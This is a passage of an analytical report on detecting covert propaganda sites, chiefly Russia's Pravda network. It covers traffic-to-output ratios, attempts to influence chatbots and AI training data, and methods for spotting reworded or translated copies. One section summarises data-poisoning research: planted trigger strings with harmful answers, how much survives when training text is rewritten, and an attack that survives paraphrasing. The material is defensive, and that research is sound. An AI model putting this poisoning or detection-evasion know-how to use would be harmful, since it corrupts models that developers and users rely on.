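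Vekaria and colleagues found nearly 80,000 cases in which sites shared an advertising account. Many had an innocent explanation, such as a common owner. But groups of sites sharing an account were more than twice as likely to contain unrelated sites if they included a misinformation site. A shared account is therefore less reliable evidence of a common operator for misinformation sites, which are the sites investigators most want to trace.

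Some publishers do not know that they are in such a group. *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) reports that advertising companies told unsuspecting site owners to list account numbers that the owners did not control. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) explains that other sites copy a reputable publisher's entries without permission to look more valuable. Payments go to the account's real owner, so a site earns nothing from a copied number unless it has a deal with that owner. An investigator should check whether the page actually sends the number when it requests an advertisement. Vekaria and colleagues used this test to confirm 297 of the groups that contained misinformation sites.

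An operator could also copy a rival's analytics code to mislead investigators. This takes almost no effort, and the resulting match would look the same as one between sites that are really linked. No such case appears in the three investigations above, but the possibility is a reason not to accuse anyone based on a single shared code.

Avoiding traces altogether is harder for an operator. Hounsel and colleagues point out that a template is easy to change, but an old domain takes either years of planning or money to buy. A site that drops words like "herald" or "tribune" from its name may escape a classifier, but readers are also less likely to take it for a newspaper. An operator can avoid most of these problems by publishing on other people's sites, where the traces are those of the host site.

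Old records are the hardest to falsify. Passive DNS databases and web archives preserve what was online at the time, so a code that two sites shared in 2014 cannot have been added in response to an investigation ten years later. TigerWeb put its logo and account codes on news portals long before anyone investigated them, and changing the live sites now would not remove the archived copies.

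## Output far larger than any readership

Shared servers and accounts can connect sites to one operator, but they don't show whom the sites are for. Some investigators have tried to infer this by comparing how much a site publishes with how many people visit it. If a site publishes thousands of articles a day and almost nobody reads them, its operator may be publishing for machines.

### Pages per visit

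The ratio of output to readership is the number of pages a site publishes divided by the number of visits people make to it in the same period. A local newspaper with 600 new articles and 200,000 visits in a month has a ratio of 0.003. A hobby blog with four posts and 80 visits has a ratio of 0.05. If the ratio is above 1, some pages have no readers unless people open more than one per visit.

Pages are easier to count than readers. An investigator can add up the dated addresses in a site's sitemap, if the sitemap is complete, or query the interface that supplies articles to the site's own pages. Some sites also number their articles in order, so an investigator can compare the numbers of two articles with known dates to find how many the site published between them.

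Visits are harder to count because only the operator has the server's logs. Outsiders rely on companies such as Similarweb, which estimate traffic partly from the browsing of a sample of internet users. The sample may include thousands of visits to a popular site but only one or none to a small site. Suppose a company sees one in every 1,000 visits and records a single visit to a site in a month. Its best estimate is 1,000 visits, but the true number could easily be anywhere from 25 to 5,600. Real services combine several kinds of data and may do better. Their estimates still leave out people who read the text elsewhere, for example in a Telegram channel or a chatbot's answer.

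### The Pravda network's output

The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, made an early estimate of how much the Pravda network publishes. In January and February 2025 its researchers picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours. The counts ran from 3 articles on the site for Guinea-Bissau to 1,112 on the Serbian-language site, with a mean of 213.4. From this, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) estimates 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or more than 3.6 million a year. (The sum uses 95 sites instead of 97, which makes little difference.)

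The estimate is rough because the sample included so few sites. The Serbian site supplied more than half of the sampled articles, and without it the same calculation gives about 2 million a year. But the sample also missed some of the busiest sites, including the American one, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. The researchers therefore expected the true figure to be higher, and later counts confirmed that it was.

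DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* (April 2025) reports 3.7 million articles, which CheckFirst had collected through the sites' own interface. These had accumulated since the summer of 2023, so the total does not confirm the 3.6 million figure, which was a yearly rate. CheckFirst has since rebuilt the collection, recovering articles it had missed and removing possible duplicates. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) gives the new totals.

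| Source | Articles | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Sunlight Project | 3.6 million a year | Early 2025 | Two-day counts on ten sites |
| DFRLab | 3.7 million | Summer 2023 to April 2025 | The sites' interface |
| Nelly P. | 6.8 million | 2025 | Rebuilt from each site's archives |
| Nelly P. | 15.0 million | June 2023 to 28 October 2026 | Rebuilt from each site's archives |

The busiest day was 15 May 2025, with 28,497 articles. The network's daily output has levelled off, although Nelly P. describes the network as still growing. Based on the totals, it averaged about 18,600 articles a day in 2025 and 17,300 in the first ten months of 2026.

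### The ratio for the American site

Traffic estimates are available for only a few of the sites. Similarweb put the American site at 955 visits in December 2024, with an average length of 29 seconds. At 3,474 articles every two days, the site would publish about 53,800 in a 31-day month. The ratio is therefore

53,800 / 955 ≈ 56 articles per visit.

The two figures come from different months, and the article count covers two days, 21 to 23 January, just after Donald Trump's second inauguration, when there was more American news than usual to copy. The numbers in the articles' addresses allow a rough check. An article from 30 January is numbered 110,092, and one from 8 February is numbered 121,882. If the site numbers its articles in order, it published about 1,300 a day in between, which lowers the ratio to about 43. The traffic estimate is less reliable, but even if the site had 5,600 visits,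 it published at least seven articles for each visit.

The ratio is lower on the network's NATO site. It published 336 articles in 48 hours, or about 5,200 a month. Similarweb estimated about 1,000 unique visitors a month, so the site published at most about five articles per visit. One site's ratio is a poor guide to the whole network.

### The argument for a machine audience

The American Sunlight Project concludes that the network's intended audience is most likely automated. It argues that few people read the sites, which are badly built for people, yet someone keeps paying to run them and so must want something other than human readers. The group suggests that the network is meant to reach the crawlers that feed search engines and AI training sets, and it introduced the term "LLM grooming" for attempts to influence language models this way. It also lists two other motives, saturating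 the web with pro-Russian content and making claims more believable through repetition, and says all three could apply at once.

The evidence that few people visit the network's 97 sites is fairly good, and it comes from social media as well as web traffic. Of the 97 sites, 67 linked to their own Telegram channels, and half of these channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The 12 working accounts on X had a median of 20 followers, and all followed each other.

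But people also see the articles on other sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, found 919 outside sites that linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025. Its analysts read one page from each of the 303 English-language sites, and *Link by link* (ISD, 2025) reports that 81% treated the Pravda article as credible. Thirty-four of the sites that treated the article as credible had more than a million visits a month, among them *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*. The study does not show how many readers followed the links. If the Similarweb figure is even roughly right, very few readers reached the American site this way, but some will have read the claim on the linking page.

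The sites' bad design is more ambiguous evidence. They have no search box, their photos and videos overlap, and scrolling sometimes fails. Machine translation also leaves errors, such as "BRIKS" for BRICS, the group of countries that includes Brazil and Russia. The researchers contrast this with RT, whose site is easy to use, and argue that Russian propagandists spend heavily when they want a human audience. However, one would also expect careless design from a small IT firm that automated everything. Some features make sense only for human readers, such as the links on many home pages to a Telegram channel for that country. The network also released many new sites in April 2024, shortly before elections to the European Parliament, which suggests that its operators hoped to reach voters.

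The operator's continued payment is good evidence of its aims only if the network is expensive to run. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that each article page cost less than $2.25 in AutoBait, an operation with more than 200 AI-written websites that the advertising-verification company DoubleVerify studied. At $2.25 a page, the Pravda network's 2025 output would have cost about $15 million, a lot to spend on pages without readers. But the network only copies and translates existing posts, so each article probably costs a small fraction of $2.25. If the network costs little more than its servers, its survival is weak evidence of what the operator wants.

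### Other reasons to keep publishing

One rival explanation is that the operator wants to rank well in search engines. The sites contain tags that specify which version of a page search engines should show in each language, and VIGINUM had already found signs of search optimisation in 2023. Links from respected sites also improve ranking, because search engines treat a link as a sign of trust even when it appears in a criticism of the article. On this explanation, the operator publishes for search engines in order to reach people. The low traffic suggests that this had largely failed on the American site by the end of 2024, but it doesn't rule out search ranking as the aim.

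Search is also hard to separate from AI, because many chatbots find pages through search engines. An operator who optimised for Google in 2023 would have become more visible to chatbots later without changing anything.

The network may also exist to get around sanctions. DFRLab favours this explanation for at least part of the output, because many of the outlets the sites copy are restricted in the EU, the United States or Canada. The five most-cited outlets, which include TASS, RIA Novosti and RT, account for about 437,000 of the 3.7 million articles in the first dataset, or 12%. Much of the rest comes from Telegram channels and smaller outlets. In Ukraine and Moldova, the most-quoted sources are all Telegram channels, probably because both countries have banned pro-Russian media. Sanctions explain less about the sites for Mali or North Korea, because those countries are friendly to Russia.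 Getting around sanctions also requires human readers, so the low traffic is again evidence against the network's success.

A contractor paid by volume would not need an audience. TigerWeb is a commercial firm, and a client who receives monthly article counts may never ask how many people read the articles. Propaganda campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, according to Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. Payment by volume would explain the huge output, poor design, lack of readers and continued funding, even without a plan to reach AI systems. However, no contract between TigerWeb and a client is public, and a contractor could just as well be selling influence over chatbots. Leaked plans from another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, list chatbots as a target, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює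 сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026).

It is also possible, though it seems unlikely, that the operator has left a cheap program running and nobody is paying much attention to it. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, found in 2024 that the sites had very little impact and seemed to run with almost no human moderation. EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* suggests that the network might be a "dummy" meant to test how the authorities would react. Since then, however, the operators have moved the sites to new addresses several times, added English versions to many of them, and opened a site for Syria shortly after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The network also kept publishing after the EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025. This maintenance suggests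 that someone is paying attention, though a contractor might do it just to keep a client.

The network's design is only partly suited to AI training. It puts the same article on dozens of sites, and training pipelines remove most such copies. The American Sunlight Project acknowledged that it did not know whether dataset builders did this. However, translation into 47 languages produces versions that a search for shared wording cannot match, and a chatbot that reads live pages may see several copies of the same article. The operators may have known little about how developers prepare their data. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow linked to the CopyCop network, seems to have understood the problem better. The Decoder quotes him telling a conference that more diverse information has more influence on the training of future AI.

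The network's output and traffic therefore don't fully support DFRLab's judgement that it is almost certainly meant to influence language models. The figures are about equally consistent with an operator who wants to reach AI systems and a contractor paid per article.

### AI content farms

Many commercial sites publish on a similar scale. Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist, began listing news sites written largely by AI in early 2024 and had found about 75 by May. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that Manach's list has grown to more than 15,000 sites in French alone. Fewer than 300 operators launched over three quarters of them, and about 100 of these operators run more than 20 sites each. Some sites deliberately spread disinformation, but Manach says most exist to make money from advertising.

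Very high output is not unusual among these sites. One French site plagiarised about 6,000 articles a day, roughly a third of the daily output of the entire Pravda network. AI authorship is also too common to be useful as evidence. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the search-optimisation company Graphite ran AI detectors on a random sample of English-language articles and classed 52% as mostly AI-generated, and 50% when it repeated the study in early 2026. If half of ordinary articles are AI-generated, AI authorship can at most double the odds that an article was planted. The detectors make mistakes, which is why Manach refuses to use them, but the true share would have to be far lower to change the conclusion.

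Some content farms have large audiences, so mass production by machine does not by itself imply a lack of readers. France's audience-measurement company, Médiamétrie, found that the 250 AI-written sites that Google's Discover feed recommended most reached 23 million people in April 2026, almost 40% of the French population. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) describes a network run largely from Vietnam that promotes invented news on Facebook. Since 2025, the network has published 355,296 posts, which have drawn more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or about 270 per post. Some of this engagement may come from fake accounts, but it still contrasts sharply with the engagement on Pravda's Telegram channels.

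Very low traffic is useful evidence against an advertising motive, especially when it continues for years, because a site funded by advertising needs visitors. If a page costs $2.25 and earns one cent per view, it needs 225 views to break even. At the same rate, the American Pravda site would have earned about $10 from its 955 visits in December 2024, assuming one page per visit. However, operators can make traffic look higher than it is. A joint investigation found more than 180 disinformation sites earning money through advertising platforms with ties to Russia, and The Insider's *More than 180 websites spreading disinformation in Europe earned ad revenue* (2026) reports that their operators use fake social media accounts to attract visitors.

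Other content farms can make money without any readers. Waugh (2025), in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, explains that some sites on Manach's list earn their income from backlinks. A business pays for a link to its website, hoping that search engines will rank it higher, and doesn't care whether anyone reads the article around the link. Such pages fit the American Sunlight Project's description well, since they are numerous, carelessly made and intended for machines, but they are commercial spam and therefore organic.

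To protect their sites, some website owners also generate pages that trap crawlers ignoring robots.txt. A program on the server generates a page full of links, each leading to another generated page, so a crawler can follow them indefinitely instead of crawling the real site. People rarely see these pages, so the ratio of pages to human visits is practically unlimited.

Jordaan gives no traffic figures for the other 14,750 or so sites on Manach's list. Suppose only one in ten of them publishes more articles than it receives visits. That would make about 1,475 such sites in French alone, compared with 88 Pravda sites in all languages. A Pravda site would then be ten times as likely as one of these content farms to have more articles than visits, but about 17 out of 18 sites with more articles than visits would still be content farms. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and measuring the real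 one would be useful.

### Chatbots and gaps in better sources

If the pages were meant for AI systems, one might expect chatbots to cite them. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov and colleagues dispute what such figures mean, arguing that chatbots cite the network mainly when a question falls into a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

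On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support the false claim. Nearly all of these citations came from Copilot.

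All 34 citations came in response to ten narrow questions, five from NewsGuard and five that the researchers wrote to match specific Pravda stories. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced no citations. Alyukov and colleagues reason that if the network had influenced the chatbots, citations would have appeared for all kinds of questions.

This is good evidence that the network had little effect on answers about well-covered topics, at least in those models, which are now old. It is weaker evidence about the cause. The 96 answers to broad questions came from repeating only three prompts, so they count for much less than 96 independent tests. Counting citations also misses any claims the models learned in training.

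A data void and a planted page are also compatible explanations. An operator who wanted to influence chatbots would do best on topics with no competing pages, and targeting those topics would produce the same pattern of citations. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely here, because the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately instead of concentrating on neglected topics. Indiscriminate copying counts against careful targeting, but it will still fill many gaps.

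The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that rates news sites, tested newer models on questions about known data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures are consistent with the 5% in the earlier study because GDI chose only topics without mainstream coverage and counted a claim as repeated even if the chatbot went on to question it. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%.

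One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Mistral answered yes in some of its eight attempts, citing the Russian Ministry of Defence. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and to the state outlets TASS and Sputnik, and added that it had found no independent confirmation. The claim was false, but these answers cited openly Russian state sources, which are organic, so they are not evidence of planted pages.

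Counting links can also miss sources that a chatbot used. Claude searched the web in two ways during the test, and only one of them produced citations, so GDI had to read the answers to work out where the claims came from. Even a perfect count would measure how visible a page is to chatbots, not whether it was planted, and visibility depends heavily on what else exists on the topic. An honest blog about a village could become a chatbot's main source because nobody else had written about the place. The Pravda sites would still be planted if no chatbot cited them.

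## What remains after rewording or translation

Dates, server records and article counts do not depend on an article's wording, but text comparison does. Language models have made it cheap to give every copy of an article its own wording, and machine translation can put each copy into another language. What an investigator can still find depends on what has changed. Suppose a covert site publishes this invented sentence:

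- Inspector Ana Ruiz said on Tuesday that the Kessler plant in Dellford had dumped 12 tonnes of waste into the Arden River.

A second site publishes a reworded version:

- About 12 tonnes of waste from a Kessler factory in Dellford ended up in the Arden River, Ana Ruiz, an inspector, announced on Tuesday.

The two versions have no five consecutive words in common. The style (features such as sentence length, grammar and range of vocabulary) has changed only a little. The named facts (people, places, dates and amounts) are the same, and so is the claim that waste from the plant polluted the river. Word sequences, style, named facts and claims each need their own method of comparison.

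### Copies that text comparison misses

Metales and colleagues tested their MinHash detector on 200 news articles. It linked 92% of edited reprints to the originals but none of the copies reworded by phi4, which was told to keep every fact, name and number. The median similarity to the originals was 0.81 for the edited reprints and 0.04 for the reworded copies. When Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the same articles, the detector again linked none of the copies, and their median similarity was 0.06.

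The similarity falls so far because a five-word shingle survives only if all five words stay in place. If each word had a 60% chance of staying, about 8% of the shingles would survive (0.6⁵), and two texts of equal length that share 8% of their shingles have a similarity of 0.04. A lower threshold would not have helped much, because even one low enough to flag 5% of other outlets' reports on similar events would have caught only 6% of phi4's rewrites.

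The same thing happened in a real campaign. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 on DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until 20 September, the site copied other outlets' articles almost word for word, changing little more than the name of the source. After that, searches for snippets of its articles found nothing, because the operators had started to reword the copied text with an OpenAI model.

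Wack and colleagues could still often trace an article to its source. The two versions had the same facts, people and quotations, appeared on the same day and used the same images. Tracing was easier because DC Weekly took its stories from a small number of outlets. A search of the whole web would turn up many more chance matches.

Rewording also left new traces. Some articles still contained the model's notes, including a note that the text favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively, in line with the context the model had received. Such a note is better evidence of planting than copied text because it reveals an instruction that the site hid from its readers.

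### The entity-novelty test

Metales and colleagues developed a test that uses some of the same clues. A reworded copy usually keeps the names and numbers of the original, whereas a reporter who covers the event independently tends to find others, such as a different witness. The test has four steps:

1. Find an earlier report on a similar topic.
2. Extract the named people, organisations, places, dates, amounts and quotations from the first 2,500 characters of each report, counting each item once.
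3. Divide the number of items that appear only in the later report by the total number of items in the later report. The result is the later report's novelty.
4. Flag the later report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4.

The original sentence about the Kessler plant contains six items: Ana Ruiz, Tuesday, Kessler, Dellford, 12 tonnes and Arden River. The reworded version also has six, and five of them match. The sixth, "about 12 tonnes", counts as new because the test accepts only exact matches. The novelty is therefore 1/6, or 0.17, and the test flags the reworded sentence as a copy.

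Suppose a third site reports that fishermen found dead trout in the Arden River near Dellford on Monday, and that the biologist Tom Okafor measured 40 times the normal level of ammonia. Three of its five items (Monday, Tom Okafor and 40) are new, so its novelty is 0.60 and the test treats the report as independent.

Invented details can hide a copy. If the rewording also mentioned a made-up witness, a Friday and three closed beaches, four of its nine items would be new, giving it a novelty of 0.44, just high enough to avoid detection.

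To check how often the test is right, two of the researchers labelled pairs of articles that seemed to cover the same event, without seeing the scores. They agreed that 100 pairs were independent reports and that 63 came from a common source, such as a press release. Journalists wrote these articles, which the researchers compared with the models' rewrites.

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen rewrite has a lower novelty than a randomly chosen independent report. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The test reached 0.98 for rewrites by phi4 and Llama 3.2, and 0.99 for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. When phi4 added invented details, the AUC was 0.95. The table shows how many reports fell below the threshold of 0.4.

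| Later report | Flagged as a copy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 91% |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 74% |
| Journalist's article from the same source | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

The test identifies few of the journalists' articles because a journalist working from a press release or agency story usually adds names and figures. Shingle comparison separated these articles from independent reports much better, with an AUC of 0.90 compared with about 0.6, because some journalists keep long passages of the source. An investigator therefore needs both methods.

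The test flags 91% of phi4's rewrites and 1% of independent pairs, a likelihood ratio of 91 for rewording over independent reporting. With only 100 independent pairs, the true false alarm rate could be about 5%, which would lower the ratio to about 17. A flag is much weaker evidence of planting, because an honest newspaper that has a model rewrite agency copy would trigger it just as often as a covert site. False alarms also add up when many outlets cover an event. Two hundred independent articles form 19,900 pairs, and at a 1% rate the test would wrongly flag about 200 of them.

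An investigator looking for a network does not need to catch every copy. Metales and colleagues had phi4 write ten versions of each of 20 articles. The test missed 6% of these copies, and all the misses came from three articles. When the copies included invented details, it missed 20% but still caught all ten versions of half the articles. Some articles seem much harder to recognise than others, however they are reworded, though 20 articles and one model are a small sample.

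The test compares items but ignores what the text says about them, so a report that Ana Ruiz denied the dumping could have the same novelty as a report that she confirmed it.

### Comparing meaning with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or more, that a language model computes from a passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share few words. Programs usually compare two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity,

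cos(a,b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and lower the more they differ.

Grouping similar passages is a good way to find one story on many sites. Hanley and colleagues, who came across the Metric Media sites, split their articles into 428 million passages of up to 100 words. They grouped these with a similarity threshold of 0.50 and discarded any group in which a single site supplied at least half of the passages. This left 146,212 stories. In a check of 30 stories, 99.3% of the passages belonged in their assigned groups.

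The method was less accurate on a separate set of article pairs that people had rated for whether both articles covered the same story. Its F1 score on that set, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.79.

Covering the same story is very weak evidence of copying, because honest outlets report on the same events. Metales and colleagues compared several embedding models and found a median similarity to the original of 0.89 to 0.98 for phi4's rewrites and 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports of the same event, depending on the model. Both are high because an embedding mostly reflects an article's topic, which rewrites and independent reports share with the original. With each method's threshold set to flag 5% of the independent reports, the embedding models caught 46% to 75% of the rewrites and entity novelty caught 91%.

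Newer embedding models have narrowed the gap. One from Google reached an AUC of 0.97 against the 100 independent pairs, compared with 0.98 for entity novelty. TF-IDF, a much older method that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, also reached 0.98. Names are among the rarest words in an article, which may be why such a simple method does so well.

Embeddings are also poor at finding a copied passage inside a longer page. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two kinds of altered page. Some contained roughly half a page copied from a Wikipedia article, surrounded by unrelated text. Others had the content of a whole article, with passages reworded or moved so that no long stretch matched. The task was to pick out the first kind. An embedding model had an AUC of 0.000, which means it practically always ranked the reworded pages above the ones with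 a copied passage. The researchers' own tool, which looks for matching word sequences in the same order, reached 0.998.

The result partly follows from the benchmark's definition of copying, which excludes rewording. But it also shows that a search for matching sequences can find a planted paragraph in a long article only if the paragraph hasn't been reworded, while an embedding of the whole page can find a reworded article but may miss a single planted paragraph.

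Rewording short texts also changes their vocabulary much more than their meaning. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase repeated social media posts from two American disinformation campaigns. Vocabulary variety rose by 44%, while a measure of similarity in meaning fell by only about 7%. The paraphrased posts were still clearly more alike than random posts.

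### Style

Style could in principle reveal that articles on different subjects have a common producer. Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism*, looked for such stylistic signs in false local news, meaning cheap, automatically generated articles on sites that pose as local papers. They sampled 40,000 articles from a collection covering 1,093 outlets. Removing articles with very similar embeddings shrank the sample by 76%, compared with 10% for a sample of genuine local news. Many of the removed articles came from templates for subjects such as crime and petrol prices. The remaining articles also differed from genuine ones in style.

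| Feature | False local news | Genuine local news |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences per article | 8.8 | 23.0 |
| Simple sentences | 60% | 44% |
| Adjectives per 1,000 words | 75 | 65 |
| Vocabulary score | 7.3 | 10.2 |

The vocabulary score is the number of different words divided by the square root of the total number of words. It tends to be lower in short articles, so part of that difference may reflect length.

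A program that used only such features reached an F1 of about 80%. BERT, a language model the researchers trained on the articles' full text, reached 89%. They then had other models rewrite the false local news, with instructions aimed at the differences they had found. BERT's F1 fell to between 61% and 69% when small open models did the rewriting, to 50% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and to 48% with GPT-4o-mini. If the two kinds of article are equally common, guessing would give about 50%.

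Further training on reworded examples raised the score to 74–75%, while the score on the original articles fell by only one to three percentage points. However, only the false local news in the test was reworded, so BERT may have learned to recognise text written by a language model instead of false local news. If so, it would also flag honest newspapers that use AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) suggests there are many such newspapers.

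Text that a model has reworded can also lack signs of AI authorship. Dash and colleagues found that leading AI-text detectors performed poorly on their paraphrased posts. Short posts contain little text for a detector to analyze, so the result may not apply to full articles.

### Translated copies

Shingle comparison cannot link an article to its translation. The entity-novelty test might work better, because many names and numbers stay the same in translation, but Metales and colleagues tested it only on English articles. The test would count a changed spelling, such as the Pravda sites' "BRIKS" for BRICS, as a new item.

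Multilingual embeddings avoid this problem by assigning similar lists of numbers to sentences with the same meaning, in any language the model supports. In *Rewrite the News*, Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) used them to study how the Slovenian Press Agency reuses foreign reports. The agency has few correspondents abroad and openly relies on exchange agreements with other agencies. The researchers compared 1,037 of its English articles, sentence by sentence, with same-day reports from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages and found 8,432 pairs of similar sentences.

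In 4,428 of these pairs, the foreign report arrived after the Slovenian article was created, so the agency could not have used it. If the agencies were only describing the same events, about half of the pairs would fall in this order by chance. The remaining 4,004 pairs are therefore weak evidence of copying on their own, although the agency's journalists confirm that they combine and adapt foreign reports. Kuntur and colleagues put the share of articles with reused content at 52%, but only 387 articles, or 37%, had a match that arrived early enough to be used. Even at 37%, text with a close counterpart in another language is common at an honest news agency.

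The method also does not show whether two texts agree. In a test on English passages, real paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.81, and near-paraphrases with a different meaning averaged 0.78. In one near-paraphrase pair, a character readily believes a statement in the first version but cannot believe it in the second.

Programs can also search for a claim instead of a copied article. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to match social media posts with claims that fact-checkers had already examined. The best program had a correct claim among its first ten results for 96% of posts when post and claim were in the same language, and the best result was 86% when they could be in different languages. In the same-language task, programs that first translated everything into English did about as well as those that used multilingual models.

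An investigator could use such a program to follow one claim through many languages. But nearly all the cross-language pairs in the competition involved English, so performance between, say, Polish and Arabic is less certain. Every post also had at least one known match, so the figures do not measure how often a program would suggest a match where none exists.

Translation also weakens the signs of AI authorship. In an experiment in "AI use in American newspapers", GPT-4.1 translated 300 English articles, some of them partly or wholly AI-generated, into 12 languages. An AI-text detector recognised AI use significantly less often after translation into every language except Japanese.

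### When developers rewrite the training text

Graf and colleagues tested what happens to planted content when developers have a model rewrite their training text. They inserted four kinds of text into quality-filtered web documents, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Documents | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
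| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |
| Trigger string followed by a harmful answer | 300 | 6.7% (the string) |
| Trigger string followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger string followed by a word-for-word repetition | 310 | 1.0% |

The rewriting removed most of the unnatural text but kept about two thirds of the planted claims. In the documents with harmful answers, 70% of the answers survived even though nearly all the trigger strings disappeared. An answer without its trigger can't teach a model to respond to that trigger, so the rewriting removes much of the backdoor along with the evidence for it. A reworded claim can still influence a model. These figures come from one rewriting model and one prompt, and other pipelines may keep more or less of the planted content.

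When a developer rewrites the text, the raw snapshot stays unchanged, so an investigator can still find the shared wording or the trigger there. If the operator rewords the articles before publishing them, the snapshot will not contain the shared wording.

Some hidden behaviours survive rewriting. The attack by Draganov and colleagues still worked after another model had paraphrased every sample in the dataset. It builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text does not openly express it, so there is no fixed string for paraphrasing to remove. The attack assumes that someone can alter a training dataset, and it is unclear whether pages on the open web could have the same effect.

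### The five signatures after each kind of change

Investigators have found the other signatures on sites that reword or translate their articles. Recorded Future traced CopyCop sites to a shared server, even though a language model had probably rewritten their news. DFRLab linked Pravda sites that publish machine translations. Daily output at DC Weekly rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the operators began rewording articles with AI, but other changes at the site may have contributed.

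Rewording doesn't change publication dates, so an investigator can still look for bursts of publication on a single site. Counting how many sites ran the same story on one day is harder, because the investigator first has to link the reworded copies.

The table marks an entry "measured" if an experiment or a real case supports it, and "inferred" if it follows from how the signature works.

| Signature | Light editing | Rewording | Translation |
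|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate text | Mostly remains: 92% of copies linked (measured) | Disappears: none of 600 rewrites linked (measured) | Disappears (inferred) |
| Trigger-like strings | Remain unless an editor deletes them (inferred) | Mostly disappear: at most 6.7% left (measured) | Unknown |
| Bursts of publication on one site | Remain (inferred) | Remain (inferred) | Remain (inferred) |
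| Shared hosting, registration and code | Remain (inferred) | Remain (measured on CopyCop sites) | Remain (measured on Pravda sites) |
| Output far beyond readership | Remains (inferred) | Output rose at DC Weekly (measured), effect on readership unknown | Remains (measured on the American Pravda site) |

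## What remains after publication on legitimate sites

An operator can reword all the articles and still leave traces in the servers and registration records of the sites that carry them. The operator can avoid this by publishing on a site that someone else runs, such as a newspaper's site or Wikipedia. The server, domain and advertising code then belong to that site, and the content reaches its existing readers. Moving planted content onto a legitimate site, or getting such a site to cite it, is laundering because it hides where the content came from.

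Laundering may also help content get into training data. If a developer ranks its sources, deduplication could keep a newspaper's copy and remove the original from an obscure site.

Every way of publishing on a legitimate site creates records that a covert site would not have, such as an edit history or an author's byline. Outsiders can see only some of these records.

### Links on Wikipedia and other sites

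Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit and asks editors to cite a source for what they add. A link to a Pravda site can get into an article because the network's operators put it there, or because an ordinary editor found the site while looking for a source. In early 2025, CheckFirst counted 1,907 links to 162 Pravda sites across 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*. The Russian edition had 922 of the links and the Ukrainian edition 580, together 79% of the total. The English edition had 133.

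More links pointed to crimea-news.com, one of the network's early local portals, than to any other site. Many of the Russian pages that cite the network are biographies or cover regional politics. An editor who needed a source on a Crimean official could easily have used the portal without knowing who ran it. However, editors have added links to the network much faster since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

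DFRLab describes the links as laundering and sees signs of coordination, partly because biographies in several languages overlap. But Wikipedia editors often translate articles and copy the references with them, which would produce the same overlap. In the Ukrainian edition, pages with these links document Russian military losses and use words such as "invasion", which a pro-Kremlin campaign would have little reason to write. DFRLab also points to months of unusually high activity. These months differ between the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and they are hard to interpret without figures for overall editing.

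The accounts that added the links would be better evidence. DFRLab does not report them, but every Wikipedia article has a public history that shows what changed, when, and under which account. If hundreds of long-standing editors who also write about other subjects added most of the links, carelessness would be the likely explanation. A campaign would be much more likely if most of the links came from twenty accounts that did little else. An investigator could check this, because CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* points readers to the published data.

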